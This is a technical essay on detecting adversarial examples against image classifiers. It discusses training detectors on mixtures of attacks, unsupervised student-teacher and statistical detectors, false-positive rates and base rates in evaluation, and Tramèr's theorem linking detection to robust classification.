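Training on a mixture of attacks could fix weaknesses that Grosse and colleagues found on MNIST when they trained on one attack at a time. After training on FGSM, their eleven-class network flagged only 9.6% of JSMA images, whose sparse perturbations were absent from its training data, and gave the rest a wrong digit. After training on JSMA, it flagged 97% of FGSM images with ε = 0.275 but only 77% of those with fainter perturbations (ε = 0.1).

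A useful mixture therefore varies the size and sparsity of the perturbations, and how far they push images past the decision boundary. Four attacks cover much of this range:

| Attack | What it adds |
|---|---|
| FGSM, with a new ε for each image | Dense perturbations of many sizes |
| JSMA | Large changes to a few pixels |
| DeepFool | Faint, dense perturbations that end just past the boundary |
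| PGD | Dense perturbations that go far past the boundary |

Adding more attacks doesn't always add variety. AutoAttack, for example, runs four attacks in order and passes an image on only if the earlier ones failed to fool the classifier. The first attack, a variant of PGD, nearly always succeeds against an undefended classifier, so a set of AutoAttack images may contain almost nothing from the other three.

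One way to check whether attacks overlap is to train a classifier to identify which attack produced each image. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) did this on ImageNet in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds*. Their classifier often confused PGD with AutoAttack, and DeepFool with Carlini and Wagner's attack. If a classifier can't tell two attacks apart, a detector of the same design probably gains little from training on both instead of one.

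### Balancing the mixture

Suppose 90% of the adversarial training images come from FGSM, 5% from JSMA and 5% from DeepFool. A detector that catches every FGSM image and misses all the others still catches 90% of them, so training does little to teach it the other two attacks. Equal shares are a sensible starting point. The builder can then check accuracy on each attack separately and add images from the attacks with the lowest accuracy.

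Each attack should contribute the same number of images to the training set after the builder has removed failed attacks. At the success rates that Xu and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, 1,000 attempts with each attack would leave 850 FGSM images, 980 DeepFool images and 1,000 JSMA images.

The mixture also has to stay in balance with the clean images. If the builder makes three altered copies of every photograph, a detector that labels everything adversarial is right 75% of the time. Assigning each photograph at random to one of the three attacks keeps the ratio of adversarial to clean images at one to one. It also saves time. At Xu and colleagues' speeds, dividing 50,000 CIFAR-10 images equally among the three attacks would take about 41 hours, 39 of them for JSMA.

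### What a mixture can cost on each attack

Training on several attacks can make a detector worse at detecting each one. In the earlier invented example, a detector's scores average 0 for clean images, 1.5 for DeepFool images and 4 for FGSM images, and training sets only the threshold. With equal numbers of FGSM and DeepFool images, the threshold that makes the fewest errors is about 1.2.

| Training attack | Threshold | Accuracy on FGSM | Accuracy on DeepFool |
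|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 98% | 64% |
| DeepFool | 0.75 | 89% | 77% |
| Both | 1.2 | 94% | 75% |

A detector trained on the mixture does slightly worse on each attack than one trained on that attack alone, but it avoids the very poor result on DeepFool. A detector that can learn a separate pattern for each attack does not have to make this compromise, though each extra pattern adds another chance of flagging a clean image by mistake.

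Ben Hmida and colleagues found no such drawback in *NeuroTrace*. When they trained their graph-based detector on all six of their CIFAR-10 attacks together, it was more accurate on each attack than a detector trained on that attack alone. Accuracy on FGSM rose from 96.75% to 99.75%, reducing the errors on 400 test images from 13 to one. On the other five attacks, accuracy rose from 97.5–99% to at least 99.75%.

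The variety of attacks may not explain the result. Each single-attack detector was trained on 800 adversarial images, and a mixture that pools all six sets would have 4,800. A fair test would limit the mixture to 800 in total. The perturbations were also large, so one detector may have had little trouble learning all six attacks.

### How mixtures do on new attacks

A detector's high scores on the attacks in its training mixture are weak evidence of how well it will detect new ones. Ben Hmida and colleagues describe their result as "multi-attack robustness" and don't call the detector "attack-agnostic", because it was trained on every attack used in the test.

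In a separate test of transfer, they trained on three white-box attacks and tested on three black-box ones, then did the reverse. The white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR. The black-box attacks were Square, which changes randomly placed squares of the image; SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the model's outputs; and SIA, which transforms parts of the image.

| Training attacks | Test attack | Accuracy | Adversarial images caught |
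|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | FGSM | 100% | 100% |
| Black-box | PGD | 96.67% | 93.33% |
| Black-box | APGD-DLR | 100% | 100% |
| White-box | Square | 98.33% | 100% |
| White-box | SPSA | 98.33% | 100% |
| White-box | SIA | 98.33% | 100% |

These percentages are consistent with test sets of 30 clean and 30 adversarial images. On sets that small, a detector that misses 5% of an attack's images on average would catch all 30 about a fifth of the time. All six attacks also had the same L∞ budget. The test shows that the detector can handle a change in how the attacker finds the perturbation, but it doesn't cover sparse perturbations or the very small ones that DeepFool makes.

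Lorenz and colleagues had much less success with a more varied mixture. Their detector uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. The model turns the input image into noise and then back into an image, usually in 1,000 steps. They expected this process to leave different traces in clean and adversarial images, and trained an ordinary image classifier to tell the results apart.

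The detector worked well when it was trained and tested on the same attack. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 96.3% for FGSM and 93.2% for PGD, both with ε = 1/255, and 88.9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. It was 93.3% for DeepFool, but the DeepFool results match those for a weak Square attack in every measure, so one set may be a copying error.

They then trained a single detector on FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack. For attacks with an adjustable budget, they used the smallest budget, 1/255, because their detectors transferred well from small perturbations to larger ones of the same kind. They described transfer to attacks outside the mixture as "very low". The other attacks in their experiments included three black-box attacks, a version of PGD confined to one part of the image, and DiffAttack, which makes its changes inside a diffusion model.

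Overlap between the training attacks may be part of the explanation. If PGD resembles AutoAttack, and DeepFool resembles Carlini and Wagner's attack, the five attacks produced only about three kinds of perturbation. They were also all white-box attacks, except for any images AutoAttack generated with its Square attack. Lorenz and colleagues doubt that adding more attacks would be enough, because an attacker could still evade a fixed detector.

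The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* was trained on just two closely related attacks, yet it did well on very different ones. It compares two representations of the same image. One is the classifier's internal features. The other is made by rounding every pixel value to a nearby prime number, and a secret key determines whether each value is rounded up or down. The detector measures how differently the image relates to its neighbours in the two representations, and passes six numbers to an SVM.

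After training on a fast gradient attack and PGD, the detector also worked on two very different attacks. It reached 95.5% accuracy on a spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image, and 95% on a patch attack, which covers part of the image with a printed-looking square.

The type of input a detector receives may therefore matter more than the number of attacks it trains on. An SVM with six inputs can hardly learn the pixel pattern of a particular attack. Lorenz and colleagues' classifier receives a whole image and has millions of weights, so it can learn such patterns easily. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies also differ in their images, attacks and target classifiers.

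### Replacing adversarial labels with a score of unusualness

A detector trained only on clean images learns what they have in common and scores each new image by how far it departs from that. The builder sets the threshold using clean images held out from training. For a false-positive rate of 5%, for example, the threshold is the score that 5% of the held-out images exceed.

With the invented scores used earlier, that threshold is 1.64, and the detector catches 99% of the FGSM images and 44% of the DeepFool images. The builder knows the false-positive rate in advance but not the share of attacks the detector will catch.

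Training only on clean images also fixes in advance which scores count as suspicious, so the detector can't learn to flag the wrong scores from a training attack, as some detectors trained on FGSM did. It can still miss PGD images that look typical of the wrong class.

A detector can also give a high score to an unusual image that isn't adversarial, such as a blurred photograph or an unfamiliar object. Researchers may disagree about which changes a detector should flag. *Provable Adversarial Detection*, for example, treats Gaussian blur as an attack but Gaussian noise as a harmless corruption.

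### Students that imitate a teacher

A network can learn such a score using a method from factory inspection. Factories have many pictures of good products and few of defective ones, so inspection systems often train only on the good ones. In the Leiden University master's thesis *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, Rojas (2025) adapted one of these systems to detect adversarial examples.

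The "teacher" is a ResNet-18 with the same weights as the target classifier. Ten smaller "student" networks learn to reproduce the teacher's features on clean images. An attack on the classifier also changes the teacher's features, and the students have had no practice at imitating the altered ones. The detector looks for two signs of this:

- the error, which is the average squared distance between the students' outputs and the teacher's
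- the variance, which is the average squared distance between each student's output and the students' mean

Suppose there are two students and one feature. On a clean image the teacher outputs 4 and the students output 3.9 and 4.1, so the error and the variance are both 0.01. On an altered image the teacher outputs 9 and the students output 5 and 7. The error is now (16 + 4)/2 = 10, and the variance is 1.

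The two quantities have different typical sizes, so the detector puts them on a common scale before adding them:

score = (error − mean error) / (standard deviation of error) + (variance − mean variance) / (standard deviation of variance)

The means and standard deviations come from clean validation images. The detector computes the score at every position in the image and averages the results, so an ordinary clean image should score close to zero.

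Rojas first measured how the score changed as FGSM's ε increased. On MNIST and on SVHN's house numbers, the score passed the thresholds for false-positive rates of 1% and 10% well before the classifier lost much accuracy. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it passed them only at an ε between 8/255 and 16/255, when the classifier was already making more mistakes. Some weaker attacks could therefore fool the classifier without being detected.

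The main comparison used 10,000 clean images and copies altered by PGD with 20 steps and ε from 4/255 to 64/255. The baselines included the Mahalanobis and LID detectors. Rojas compared areas under the ROC curve only up to a false-positive rate of 20%, since few operators would accept a higher rate.

On MNIST and SVHN, the students did slightly better than the Mahalanobis detector at small ε, and LID did worst. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector was clearly the best. The students did better than LID on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet.

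Rojas suggests that varied photographs make the students' task harder. The students have to learn how the teacher turns any image into features, while the Mahalanobis and LID detectors only model the features. Larger students might narrow the gap, but Rojas lacked the computing power to try them.

On SVHN, an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to fool both it and the classifier succeeded about 20% of the time against the students and nearly always against the other detectors. The same attack failed against every detector on MNIST and usually succeeded against all of them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

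### A statistical test for batches of images

Grosse and colleagues also tested a method that needs no adversarial training images and no neural network. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy to compare a batch of suspect images with a batch of clean ones. The method resamples the images 10,000 times to estimate how large a discrepancy would occur by chance. It raises an alarm if a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time.

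The test accepted about 95% of clean batches, as expected at this setting. On MNIST, it rejected all 200 batches of 50 FGSM images with ε = 0.275. It needed batches of 100 images to detect JSMA, and even 500 images were not enough to detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per image. Faint or sparse changes are therefore hard to detect even when the detector has not been biased by training on a particular attack.

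Grosse and colleagues then considered an attacker who uses several attacks at once, such as FGSM and JSMA. The test became less reliable on mixed batches, especially when one of the attacks was hard to detect by itself. Adding clean images to a batch also weakened the test. Because the test compares batches, these results don't show how a detector trained on both FGSM and JSMA would perform.

The test may show that a batch contains adversarial images, but not which ones they are. This makes it unsuitable for a passport gate, where each photograph must be checked individually, but a company could use it on a day's uploads to decide whether to look more closely.

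### How attack images return through the settings

A detector trained only on clean images can still depend on an attack if its builder picks the threshold that best separates clean images from FGSM images. With the invented scores, that threshold would be 2, and the same network would catch 31% of DeepFool images instead of the 44% it catches at a threshold of 1.64.

Other settings can have the same effect. Rojas trained the students on clean images but used FGSM images to decide which version of their weights to keep. Rojas argues that this step is optional and that the choice of attack should matter less than in ordinary supervised training. That seems reasonable, but the main comparison in the thesis uses PGD, a close relative of FGSM, for testing, so it can't show how much the choice would matter for JSMA or DeepFool.

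The Mahalanobis detector depends on attack images more directly. It learns the typical features of each class from clean images, but the version that Rojas tested also used FGSM images to weight the classifier's layers. The LID detector similarly computes a statistic without labels and then fits a supervised model to it. Calling such methods "unsupervised" would therefore be misleading.

To avoid this dependence, a builder has to make every choice using only clean images, including when to stop training. For the students, that could mean keeping the weights that best imitate the teacher on new clean images. But those weights might not be the best at detecting attacks, because students that copy the teacher too well could also copy its response to an attack.

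### Which approach did better

*Provable Adversarial Detection* allows a direct comparison on unseen attacks, although the detectors have different designs. Two of them need no adversarial training images. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output before and after smoothing the image. MagNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images, and flags those that it rebuilds badly. Both took their thresholds from clean images. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10:

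| Unseen attack | Detector trained on fast gradient and PGD | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 97.5% | 90% | 60% |
| Square | 93.5% | 94.5% | 45% |
| Spatial | 95.5% | 92.5% | 48% |
| Patch | 95% | 89.5% | 45% |

The detector trained on two attacks did best on three of the four attacks, and feature squeezing did narrowly better on Square. MagNet detected 15% of the Square and patch images. Training a detector without adversarial images evidently doesn't guarantee that it will work on every attack.

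Feature squeezing isn't trained on any attack, so its results shouldn't depend on which attacks the other detectors trained on. Yet its accuracy on patch images was 67.8% in the paper's main comparison and 89.5% in this test. The images or settings must have differed, so subtracting one table from the other wouldn't correctly measure how much accuracy the other detectors lost when their training attacks changed.

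In Rojas's experiments, the students trained only on clean images did best on digits and house numbers, while the Mahalanobis detector, which was partly fitted to FGSM, did best on more varied photographs. The comparison somewhat favours the Mahalanobis detector because FGSM and PGD are closely related. JSMA would have been a harder test of what that detector had learned from FGSM.

None of these studies trained the same detector both ways. The Mahalanobis detector would suit this experiment because researchers could weight its layers equally, fit the weights to FGSM alone, or fit them to a mixture of FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool. Testing all three versions on the same unseen attacks would show how much training on adversarial images helped.

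A builder can combine the two approaches by training a detector on a mixture of attacks and setting its threshold on clean images. Another option is to run a mixture-trained detector alongside one trained only on clean images, and flag an image if either detector flags it. This could catch attacks that one of them misses, but it can also raise the false alarm rate. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images, the pair will flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they wrongly flag the same images.

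## Testing whether a detector generalises

Nobody can test a detector on every possible attack, but its builder can test it on attacks that had no influence on its design. A careful test has six steps:

1. Set aside whole families of attack for the final test.
2. Train the detector and choose all its settings without using those families.
3. Fix the threshold beforehand, using clean images that played no part in training.
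4. Run the held-out attacks at several budgets, and keep only the images that fool the classifier.
5. Report the share of images caught for each attack and budget, along with the false-positive rate.
6. Measure the false-positive rate again on images with harmless changes, such as noise, blur and compression.

### Holding out whole families

Separating training and test attacks only by name can leave very similar attacks in both sets. In one test, Yang and colleagues trained on FGSM and tested on PGD, which is essentially FGSM repeated in small steps. A stricter test would group FGSM, PGD and the iterative gradient sign attack in one family, JSMA and other sparse attacks in another, and DeepFool and other attacks that minimise L2 size in a third. Each family could then be held out in turn while the detector is trained on the other two.

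Tuning can leak information about the test attacks even if training doesn't. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) tuned detectors on one attack at a time. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, MagNet detected every image from the iterative gradient sign attack when tuned on that attack, but none of them when tuned on DeepFool. MagNet trains only on clean images, so the difference came entirely from the tuning.

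The detector's threshold is also a setting. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) compares thresholds by their accuracy on the attacks in the test, including FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, and highlights 0.1, which gives more than 75% accuracy on most of them. Someone installing the detector would have to choose a threshold without such results for the attacks it will face.

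### Varying the attack and discarding failures

Large perturbations tend to be easier to detect, so a test at a single large budget can be misleading. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) ran PGD at seven L2 budgets, from 0.125 to 2. They also varied the attack's objective. Maximising the usual cross-entropy loss pushes an image into a wrong class, while maximising a loss based on Gini impurity, which is highest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly, moves the image to where the classifier is least certain.

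Changing only the attack's loss can make a detector much less effective. In tests on CIFAR-10 that limited the sum of the absolute pixel changes, feature squeezing had an AUC of 0.93 against PGD with the usual loss and 0.74 against PGD with the Gini loss.

A test should count failed attacks separately from successful ones. One of Feldsar and colleagues' detectors flags an image when simpler models, trained to imitate the classifier, give it a different label than the classifier does. On MNIST it caught 91% of the attack images that fooled the classifier but only 7% of those that didn't. FGSM with ε = 0.1 fooled the classifier on about 8% of the digits, and the detector caught 72% of these. If it also flagged 7% of the failed FGSM images, its detection rate across all the FGSM images would be only about 12%.

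Discarding failed attacks can leave very few images. The 72% detection rate is consistent with 42 detections out of 58 successful attacks, which would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. A test report should therefore include the number of successful attacks as well as the percentage detected.

### Detection at a stated false-positive rate

A detector with a high AUC may still fail at a practical threshold. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested network security detectors by holding out one type of attack at a time from training. One detector had an AUC of 0.949 on held-out port scans but caught only 10% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. Most port scans scored higher than most of the harmless traffic, but not higher than the top 1% of it.

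The same thing happens with the invented scores used earlier, which average 0 for clean images and 1.5 for DeepFool images. The AUC is 0.86, but a threshold that flags 1% of clean images catches only 20% of the DeepFool images. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends measuring the area under the ROC curve only where the false-positive rate is low enough to be practical.

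Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many clean images. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that their detector caught 89% of APGD-DLR images at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with an overall accuracy of 97.5%. They had 200 clean test images, so the 1% threshold depended on just two of them. In their test of transfer from black-box to white-box attacks, the detector raised no false alarms, but the results are consistent with a test set containing only 30 clean images. With that many images, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 9.5% would have a 5% chance of flagging none. If there were no false alarms on 3,000 clean images, the same reasoning would put the rate below about 0.1%.

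### How an average hides a failure

Feldsar and colleagues tested several detectors with thresholds set to flag about 5% of clean images. Subset Scanning looks for groups of unusually active units in the classifier. The combined detector is their own, and uses both disagreement and low confidence among the simpler models. The table gives the share of successful adversarial images caught on CIFAR-10, averaged over three budgets for each of the last three attacks:

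| Attack | Subset Scanning | Feature squeezing | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 5% | 96% | 85% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 94% | 83% |
| JSMA | 8% | 75% | 90% |
| FGSM | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| PGD | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Subset Scanning's overall detection rate in the paper is 59%, which also includes attacks that use one perturbation for many images. That figure doesn't show how much detection varied by attack. The detector caught every FGSM image but almost no DeepFool or JSMA images, on which it did little better than flagging 5% of images at random.

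The average also depends on how the tester counts attacks. Subset Scanning averages 77% if every budget in the table counts as a separate attack, 53% if each of the six methods counts once, and 30% if FGSM, the iterative attack and PGD count as a single family. A tester could therefore raise the average just by adding more versions of FGSM.

The figures for feature squeezing may be too low. Feldsar and colleagues couldn't reproduce the better CIFAR-10 results that Xu and colleagues reported, and suspect the two groups generated their adversarial images differently.

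Granese and colleagues use a stricter score, in which an image counts as caught only if the detector catches every successful attack on it. A detector that catches 90% of the images from each of four attacks would still score 90% if it missed the same images every time, but only 66% (0.9⁴) if its misses were independent. An attacker who can try all four attacks would look for one that the detector misses.

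On CIFAR-10, the LID detector had to flag 57% of clean images to catch 95% of the L∞ attacks that used the usual loss. Under the stricter score, with four different losses, it had to flag 91%. Adding attacks makes this score stricter, so a fair comparison between two detectors must use the same set of attacks.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common adversarial inputs are. If a detector catches 90% of adversarial images and flags 5% of clean ones, about 95% of its alarms are correct on a test set that is half adversarial. If only one input in 1,000 is adversarial, then out of 100,000 inputs the detector catches 90 of the 100 adversarial ones and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are correct.

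The share of alarms that are correct is the detector's precision. If p is the share of inputs that are adversarial, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

This table shows the precision of a detector that catches 90% of adversarial images:

| Adversarial inputs | 5% false positives | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
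|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

When attacks are rare, reducing false positives raises precision far more than catching more attacks does. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector flags 5% of clean inputs, only 2% of its alarms will be correct, even if it catches every attack.

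*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces this argument to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and finds that researchers are still unclear about how low a false-positive rate needs to be. Papers on adversarial examples also report precision on balanced test sets. *CausAdv* (2024) reports 87% precision for a detector on PGD images from CIFAR-10 and takes this as a sign of few false positives. The detector caught 70% of the PGD images and flagged 10% of the clean ones. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, its precision would be about 0.7%.

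How much precision an operator needs depends on how much work each false alarm creates. A system that checks 10,000 images a day at a 5% false-positive rate raises about 500 false alarms. That may be acceptable if each one triggers a second automatic check, but not if a person must review each one. The share of inputs that are attacks is rarely known, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on testing defences against AI impersonation, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible shares. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks should make up a larger share of the inputs.

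### Harmless noise, blur and compression

Clean test images usually come from the same tidy collection as the training images, while images in real use may be noisy, blurred or heavily compressed. A detector that has learned to recognise fine-grained roughness may flag these as adversarial too. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) recommended testing defences on collections such as ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, according to *Discerning the Chaos* (2024).

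This test must keep the detector's original threshold, since the operator won't know which images are noisy. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) runs it with random noise, using only images whose predicted label the noise left unchanged. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images, the detector flagged 4.8% of images with noise of 4/255, 4.5% with noise of 8/255, and 17.5% with noise of 32/255. At a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of clean images, it still flagged 12.4% of images with noise of 32/255.

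One remedy is to add harmless changes to the training data and label them clean. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, did this with two kinds of noise and with compression. They report recall and precision, which imply these false-positive rates:

| Images without an attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6% | 12% |
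| Gaussian noise | 7% | 17% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 16% | 17% |
| Compression | 1.5% | 9% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the scores differ little from those on unaltered images. That fairly describes the accuracies, but the false-positive rate for salt-and-pepper noise on CIFAR-10 was more than double the rate for unaltered images. The detector had also trained on these kinds of change, so a harder test would hold one out, for example by training on noise and compression and testing on blur.

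A detector can also mistake unaltered images for adversarial ones if they show unfamiliar subjects. Wang and colleagues trained a detector on face photographs and tested it on ImageNet. It caught nearly all the adversarial images, but its precision of 55% implies that it also flagged about 82% of the clean ones. A detector trained on ImageNet and tested on the same face photographs flagged almost no clean images. This suggests that detectors need training on varied images as well as varied attacks.

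The target classifier can change too, for instance when its owner replaces it with a newer model. *Provable Adversarial Detection* trains detectors on attacks against one network and tests them on attacks against another. Its own detector's accuracy on Square images fell from 93.5% to 87%, and an older detector's fell from 88% to 51%.

### Tramèr's theorem, step by step

Even varied test attacks produce only a tiny fraction of the changes that fit within a perturbation budget. Tramèr's theorem provides a way to check claims that a detector can handle all of these changes. It applies to a model that either labels an image or rejects it. Such a model is robust on a clean image at distance ε if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε.

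From any such model, one can build a classifier that always outputs a label:

1. Run the model on the image. If it outputs a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search every point within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that point.
3. If there is no such point, pick a label at random.

Suppose the model is robust on a clean image x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2. The new classifier could fail in three ways, each of which contradicts the model's robustness. If step 1 gives a wrong label, the model mislabels a point within ε/2 of x. If step 2 gives a wrong label, the model mislabels a point within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x. If the classifier reaches step 3, the model rejects x itself, because the search includes x. The new classifier is therefore correct on every altered version of x within ε/2.

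A one-dimensional example shows why the distance is halved. Suppose the clean image is at 0 and ε is 8, so every accepted point between −8 and 8 has the correct label. If the attacker moves the image to 4, a search of radius 4 covers the points from 0 to 8, which include the clean image and no accepted point with a wrong label. If the attacker moves it to 6, the search needs a radius of 6 to reach the clean image. It then extends to 12, and an accepted point at 10 may have the wrong label. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct about half as many errors as they can detect.

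The theorem holds for any true measure of distance, including the number of changed pixels. A detector that is robust to any change of 112 pixels, the limit in the original JSMA experiment, would yield a classifier that is robust to any change of 56.

Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently labelled point within ε/2. It may reject many clean images, because it rejects every image that close to a decision boundary.

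Both constructions need a search that is impractical for a deep network, but neither needs more training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but its accuracy on new images is much lower. So a classifier far more robust than any known one would be a major discovery even if it were slow.

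### What published detectors implied

To apply the theorem, Tramèr turned each detector's published results into a minimum robust accuracy:

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − classifier's error on clean images − false-positive rate − share of attacks missed

Subtracting the three error rates from 100% gives a cautious estimate of robust accuracy, because one image may count towards more than one kind of error. For one CIFAR-10 detector, the error rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 budget of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at half that budget.

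Several detectors discussed above were among the 14 he examined:

| Detector | Data and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues' extra class | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

None of the papers behind the 12 implausible results reported a breakthrough in robust classification. Some of the budgets were obviously too large to defend against. One detector's results on MNIST covered an L2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker with that budget could often replace one digit with another.

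Detectors with mathematically proven robustness perform about as well as proven classifiers at half the perturbation size. One such detector had a proven robust accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, close to the 39% for a proven classifier at 4/255. This supports Tramèr's view that the large gaps reported for other detectors came from weak tests rather than from a hidden advantage of detection.

### What the theorem does not cover

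The theorem doesn't apply to a detector whose builder claims only that it catches certain fixed attacks. Tramèr treated results on fixed attacks as estimates of the worst case because many papers presented them as evidence of general robustness. Even if a detector does catch 99% of FGSM images, the classifier's search could still find another altered image that the detector accepts with a wrong label, so the FGSM result implies nothing about a robust classifier.

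The theorem also doesn't cover adversarial patches, which alter one connected area of an image, if the size of a change is defined as the size of the patch needed to make it. The proof requires that two small changes made in succession add up to a change no larger than the sum of their sizes. But two small patches in opposite corners produce a change that a single patch could make only by covering the whole image.

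The theorem also assumes that the model stays the same during the test. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies models that can reject images and that adapt to the unlabelled test images, including any that an attacker has altered. Their method reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier result they cite. It is better suited to classifying images in batches than one at a time as they arrive.

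The theorem also does not rule out a fast detector where an equally good classifier would be too slow. It compares what is possible with unlimited computing time, whereas a practical system has to respond within seconds.

Detectors that did well on fixed attacks have often failed against attackers who took the detector into account. The six-step test uses only fixed attacks, so a good result is evidence that the detector can catch unfamiliar attacks of the kinds tested, but not that it can catch attacks designed to evade it.
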